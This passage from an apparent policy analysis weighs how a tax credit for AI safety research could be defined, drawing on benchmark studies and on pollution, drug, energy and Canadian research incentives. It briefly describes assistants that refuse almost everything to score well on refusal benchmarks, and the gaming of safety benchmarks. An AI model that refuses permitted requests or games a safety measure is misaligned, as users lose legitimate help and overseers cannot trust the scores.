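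Removing an item from the list is also simpler for equipment than for AI training. A company that bought a heat pump in 2024 keeps its allowance if heat pumps leave the list in 2025, because it bought the machine once and the government has already paid its share. A chatbot developer repeats its preference training (RLHF) for every new model. If RLHF left the list, the developer would lose the credit for the next round of training, even if it had planned its budget years ahead.

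Annual revision cannot exclude every company that would have bought the equipment anyway. If the subsidy is a share s of the price, and a share f of the subsidized spending would have happened without it, the government's cost for each additional euro of investment is:

> cost per additional euro = s / (1 − f)

The Dutch allowance is worth about 10.3 cents per euro spent, so the government pays 21 cents for each additional euro of spending if half the spending would have happened anyway, and 41 cents if three quarters would have. At a rate of 25%, it would pay 50 cents and a full euro. A safety credit at that rate would therefore need a more accurate list than the Dutch one to get the same value for money, and it is harder to know what companies would do on their own in AI safety.

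### Who decides, and when

The table compares the three incentives and applies each to RLHF.

| | US pollution equipment | US orphan drugs | Dutch energy list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A state agency and EPA certify the equipment, and the Treasury settles its tax treatment | The FDA designates the drug, and the IRS handles the credit | The government sets the list, and officials check each claim against it |
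| When | Around the time of the investment | Before the credited trials | Every year, before companies invest |
| Evidence | What the equipment does, and its expected effect on output, costs and profits | The number of patients, or expected sales | Technical specifications, or energy saved per euro |
| If the work turns out to pay | Expected gains reduce or cancel the benefit, but unexpected profits do not | The company keeps the credit | Earlier buyers keep the allowance, and the item may leave the next list |
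| RLHF in 2017 | Probably passes the commercial exclusion | Probably qualifies for designation | Qualifies only if officials have listed it |
| RLHF in 2023 | Fails the commercial exclusion | The credit has ended with commercial release | Leaves the list at about this time |

In each case, people who understand the technology do much of the classifying. EPA's engineers know what a scrubber does, and the FDA's reviewers can judge whether a disease is rare. Both agencies also regulate the companies that apply, so a company that gives EPA a false account of its equipment risks more than its tax benefit. NIST could advise on AI, but it has no comparable authority over AI developers.

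None of the three incentives makes a company repay the subsidy because its work succeeded unexpectedly. Section 169 comes closest to penalizing success, but its test is what the company could foresee when it invested. A safety credit on the same principle would pay for RLHF in 2017 but not in 2023, since by then any developer could see what the training was worth.

The older incentives also cover things that are easier to separate from a company's other work. A scrubber, a clinical trial and a heat pump each have a clear beginning and a separate price. The hypothetical developer's $100 million of RLHF training continues from one model to the next, and the same staff and chips serve both the researchers and the product team. The developer would have to divide that work into projects with their own plans and budgets before an official could designate it, list it or measure its commercial benefit.

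## Measured effects and combined tests

A government could pay for results instead of sorting a developer's work into projects. Under an effect test, a developer would earn the credit for making its systems measurably safer, and examiners would not need to ask why it did the work or what kind of work it was. Congress already uses a similar test for electricity.

### Clean power credits

The two older American credits for renewable power, Sections 45 and 48 of the tax code, work like activity lists. They name eligible sources, such as wind, solar and biomass, and exclude nuclear power and technologies not yet invented. They apply to plants whose construction began before the end of 2024.

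The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created two tax credits, sections 45Y and 48E, for power plants that start operating in 2025 or later. A company that meets rules on wages and apprenticeships can claim either 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years under 45Y or 30% of its capital costs under 48E. Any source of electricity qualifies if its greenhouse gas emissions rate "is not greater than zero". The Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026) points out that this wording is far simpler than the old requirements but leaves the complicated part to regulators.

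The IRS decided to count everything a plant emits in producing electricity during its first ten years, but not emissions from construction, maintenance or backup generators. It converts other gases into carbon dioxide according to how much they warm the planet over 100 years. It treats solar, wind, nuclear, hydropower, geothermal and marine plants as having zero emissions, so their owners qualify without measuring anything. The owner of any other kind of plant can ask the Department of Energy for an assessment.

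In practice, most plants qualify because the IRS has put their technology on a list. The list is reliable because a wind turbine burns no fuel, no matter who owns it or what they use the electricity for. Officials can measure or calculate the emissions of less familiar plants. Zero is also a natural threshold, so officials do not have to decide what level of emissions to allow.

The tax law of July 2025 kept this structure, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act Is Very Ugly*, but added exceptions unrelated to emissions. Wind and solar plants now qualify only if construction began before 5 July 2026 or they start producing electricity before 2028. Other technologies get the full credit if construction begins before 2034, and part of it if construction begins in 2034 or 2035. Fuel cells qualify for the section 48E credit whatever they emit. Projects can also lose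 either credit under new restrictions on foreign entities, which Akin's *Significant Cuts to IRA Clean Energy Tax Credits* describes. Congress started naming technologies again after three years, so an effect test offers little protection against lobbying.

### Safety scores and capability scores

An effect test for AI would need a measure of safety that does not simply rise whenever a model becomes more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether the usual safety benchmarks (standard tests) provide one. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

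They began by giving each language model a single capability score. They took 12 benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the results so that each benchmark had an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. They then looked for the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component:

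> capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is the weight on that benchmark. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others, so for 26 chat models this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues then compared how the same models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, and the researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

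| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Recognizing moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
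| Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. On a few benchmarks, such as those for flattery and weapons knowledge, more capable models did much worse.

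The first two rows, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, matter most for RLHF, which also aims for answers that people prefer. In Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences. MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the computing power used in training. If the government gave the credit for higher scores on these benchmarks, a developer could earn it by training a larger model.

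These figures compare finished models, so they do not show how much of RLHF's effect is a gain in capability. For example, capability scores would not have predicted that the smallest InstructGPT would beat the full-sized GPT-3. A better test would be to train the same model with and without RLHF. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to a rule requiring this, because researchers have gradually stopped following similar ones before. A tax authority could enforce the rule, but the developer would have to pay for a second training run to find out how much credit it was owed.

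Researchers disagree about which benchmarks measure safety. Ren and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark because developers often use it as one. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, instead uses ratings from the same website to measure general capability. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between those ratings and safety.

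The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. If Congress wrote "calibration" into a law and left the formula to the Treasury, the Treasury would in effect decide whether to subsidize capability.

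### Checks from 2026

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed these results. Model rankings on ethics benchmarks matched rankings on capability benchmarks more closely than they matched rankings on other ethics benchmarks. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models again tended to do worse. The findings held when the researchers separately analysed models released before and after October 2024.

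They also found that safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often disagreed. Correlations between two benchmarks of refusal, or two of bias, were frequently near or below zero. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model to grade the answers than if both claimed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues warn that the benchmarks may disagree because safety has many aspects, and that the disagreement does not prove they are bad. Either way, a tax authority would face the problem that a developer could choose whichever benchmark favoured it.

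A developer could also game a benchmark outright. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its headline measure, the F1 score, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score:

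> F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That score is higher than those of five of the 21 real models tested, although the program cannot tell safe records from unsafe ones. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, would be only 0.5.

The same problem arises when a benchmark counts refusals. Desai and colleagues found that models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on benchmarks that penalize refusing harmless ones. If the credit depended only on refusing harmful requests, a developer could qualify by making its assistant refuse almost everything. Officials would have to base the credit on both scores and decide how many wrongly refused customers to accept for each harmful request blocked.

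Small samples also make correlations unreliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a tax authority that tried to separate safety from capability using only those models would often have a similarly small sample.

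It may still be possible to measure safety. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, criticizes the field for overlooking methods that safety engineers have developed over decades. AI developers have no measures of safety as settled as the methods power plant owners use to measure emissions.

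### Safety relative to capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety research be judged by whether it improves safety more than advances in model capabilities would have by default. They asked researchers to report how much any new method improves a safety measure and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or scores in Atari games. They called capability gains that are a side effect of safety research "capabilities externalities" and advised cautious researchers to avoid them.

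They described the goal as a better "safety-capabilities ratio", but a tax authority could not safely use an actual ratio. A method that raised a safety score by one point and capability by a tenth of a point would have a ratio of 10. A method that raised safety by 20 points and capability by four would have a ratio of 5, although it achieved far more. It would be better to subtract the gain that normally comes with capability:

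> extra safety = gain in safety score − b × gain in capability score

Here b is the number of safety points that usually come with one point of capability. Suppose b is 2 on a test of honesty. A method that adds 10 points of honesty and 3 of capability produces 10 − (2 × 3) = 4 points of extra safety. A larger model that adds 10 points of honesty and 5 of capability produces none, because 10 − (2 × 5) = 0.

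This formula would exclude most ordinary product development, but b is hard to estimate and changes over time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the team behind Safetywashing, observes that truthfulness seemed less closely related to scale in weaker models than in later ones, and suggests the same may happen with flattery. A developer's credit for identical work could therefore depend on which year's models the Treasury used for comparison.

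A deeper objection is that safety progress can lower risk even when it comes with more capability. Suppose a method cuts the chance that a model causes a serious accident from 4% to 2%, but makes the model capable enough that an accident would do 50% more damage. Expected damage still falls by a quarter. The method might get no credit under the formula if other capable models had improved in the same way. Developers are also more likely to adopt such a method, as Lightman and colleagues hoped they would with process supervision. The Bitter Lesson post itself describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that they improve together.

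Ren and colleagues reply that greater capability does not reliably reduce overall risk. In their results, models that knew more about ethics also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. In the example above, expected damage would rise by half if the more capable model could do three times as much damage instead of 50% more. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that safety researchers do not need to advance capabilities, because many other people already do.

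This last point is decisive for a tax credit, because companies will pay for most of these gains themselves. But the formula, like the 5% limit on pollution equipment, would be too harsh on work that costs more than the resulting product improvement is worth.

Under an effect test, research that fails or takes years to be useful would also earn no credit. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks, so interpretability research might not qualify. Measurements would be more useful as evidence than as the test itself. For example, a company claiming the credit for a new safety benchmark could report its correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend for all such benchmarks, and an examiner could question a correlation as high as MT-Bench's.

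### Canada's combined test

Canada's tax incentives for research use one definition that combines a purpose, a list of supporting work and a list of exclusions. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines on the eligibility of work for scientific research and experimental development* (2021) reduce the first part to two questions, and the work must pass both. The "why" question is whether a company did the work to advance scientific knowledge or achieve a technological advancement. The "how" question is whether it investigated systematically, by forming a hypothesis, testing it and drawing conclusions.

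The second part covers eight kinds of support work: engineering, design, operations research, mathematical analysis, computer programming, data collection, testing and psychological research. Each qualifies only if it directly supports eligible research and is "commensurate with the needs" of that research. The Government of Canada's *What work is eligible* explains that this means matching the amount, size, extent or duration that the research requires. A company that needs 1,000 tests for an experiment cannot claim for 10,000.

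The third part excludes market research, routine testing and quality control, social science, mineral prospecting, commercial production, style changes and routine data collection. Officials consider these exclusions only after they have found some eligible work. A company that does research while prospecting for minerals therefore loses only its claim for the prospecting.

Data collection and testing appear in both lists, and purpose decides which list applies. A company can claim the cost of data it collects specifically for an experiment, but not the cost of the same data collected to check the quality of its products, even if its researchers later find the data useful. For a chatbot developer, this rule would separate ratings bought to train its assistant from ratings bought to study where raters go wrong.

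The purpose test that Canadian officials apply is easier than one for a safety credit would be. They ask whether a company was trying to resolve an uncertainty that existing knowledge could not settle, and they can check that against the scientific literature and the company's records. Experimental development includes improving a company's own products, so officials do not have to decide whether the company put the public or its shareholders first. Failed projects can also qualify, because a company can learn from an idea that does not work.

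The RLHF experiments of 2017 would easily pass the Canadian test. Routine training of a commercial assistant in 2023 would probably fail, because it was commercial use of a process that developers already understood. But the test covers all kinds of research, including research that makes AI more capable, so a safety credit would need a narrower purpose.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause adapts the Canadian pattern to AI safety. It is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

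> (1) A taxpayer may claim the credit for systematic research that it undertakes primarily to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from artificial intelligence systems. (2) Unless the Secretary of the Treasury shows otherwise, research into any of the following meets the purpose in (1): (a) how a model's internal computations produce its outputs; (b) where human or AI raters make mistakes, or how models learn to exploit those mistakes; and (c) new ways to find inputs that make a model fail or misbehave. (3) Computing, data collection, engineering and testing qualify to the extent that research under (1) needs them and they directly support it. (4) A taxpayer may not claim the credit for applying a method that is in general commercial use, or for routine testing, but research into the failures of such a method may still qualify.

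The Treasury would publish a yearly finding on which methods are in general commercial use.

Under paragraph (2), a company doing interpretability research is presumed to qualify, and an examiner who disagrees must produce evidence. A company doing research that is not named must prove the research's purpose. OpenAI would have had to do this in 2017, and Christiano's 2015 post would have helped. Because the presumption can be rebutted, the Treasury can refuse the credit for work that merely resembles safety research. If a company examined a model's computations solely to make the model cheaper to run, its project plan would probably be enough to defeat the claim.

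The table applies the clause to the invented developer, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | Spending | Main purpose is safety? | Excluded by (4)? | Credit at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF training of its commercial assistant | 100 | No | Yes, in general commercial use | 0 |
| Research into where human raters fail | 20 | Presumed | No | 5 |
| Interpretability | 15 | Presumed | No | 3.75 |
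| Adversarial testing | 15 | Unclear | Yes, routine testing | 0 |
| Total | 150 | | | 8.75 |

The result is 67 cents for each additional dollar, the same as under the narrow definition that covered only rater research and interpretability. The developer could still claim the credit for a promising idea that nobody had listed.

### Where the clause still fails

The developer would have spent $22 million on rater research and interpretability without the credit, so $5.5 million of the $8.75 million pays for work it had already planned. Only a baseline or a lower rate could reduce this waste, because the planned research and the additional research are the same kind of work.

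Relabelling also remains possible. The developer might move $10 million of ordinary ratings into its rater research budget and claim another $2.5 million. If the research needed only $1 million of those ratings, paragraph (3) would limit the gain to $250,000, but to apply that limit an examiner would have to know how many ratings such a study needs. The presumption makes some false claims easier because the company holds most of the evidence the Treasury would need to rebut it.

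The exclusion for general commercial use also takes effect late. It would not have covered RLHF until 2023, and before then the only barrier to a company claiming for its product training would have been the word "primarily". Canada avoids this delay by excluding commercial production from the start. A safety credit could do the same, but officials would then have to distinguish production from experiments on a model already for sale, as OpenAI's was.

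Some useful work would not qualify for the credit because of what other companies do. The invented developer tests its models before release with or without a subsidy, so the public loses nothing if its routine testing is excluded. A company with three employees might skip those tests because it cannot afford them. The credit could lead it to run them, but its claim would fail under paragraph (4) because larger companies already treat such tests as routine.
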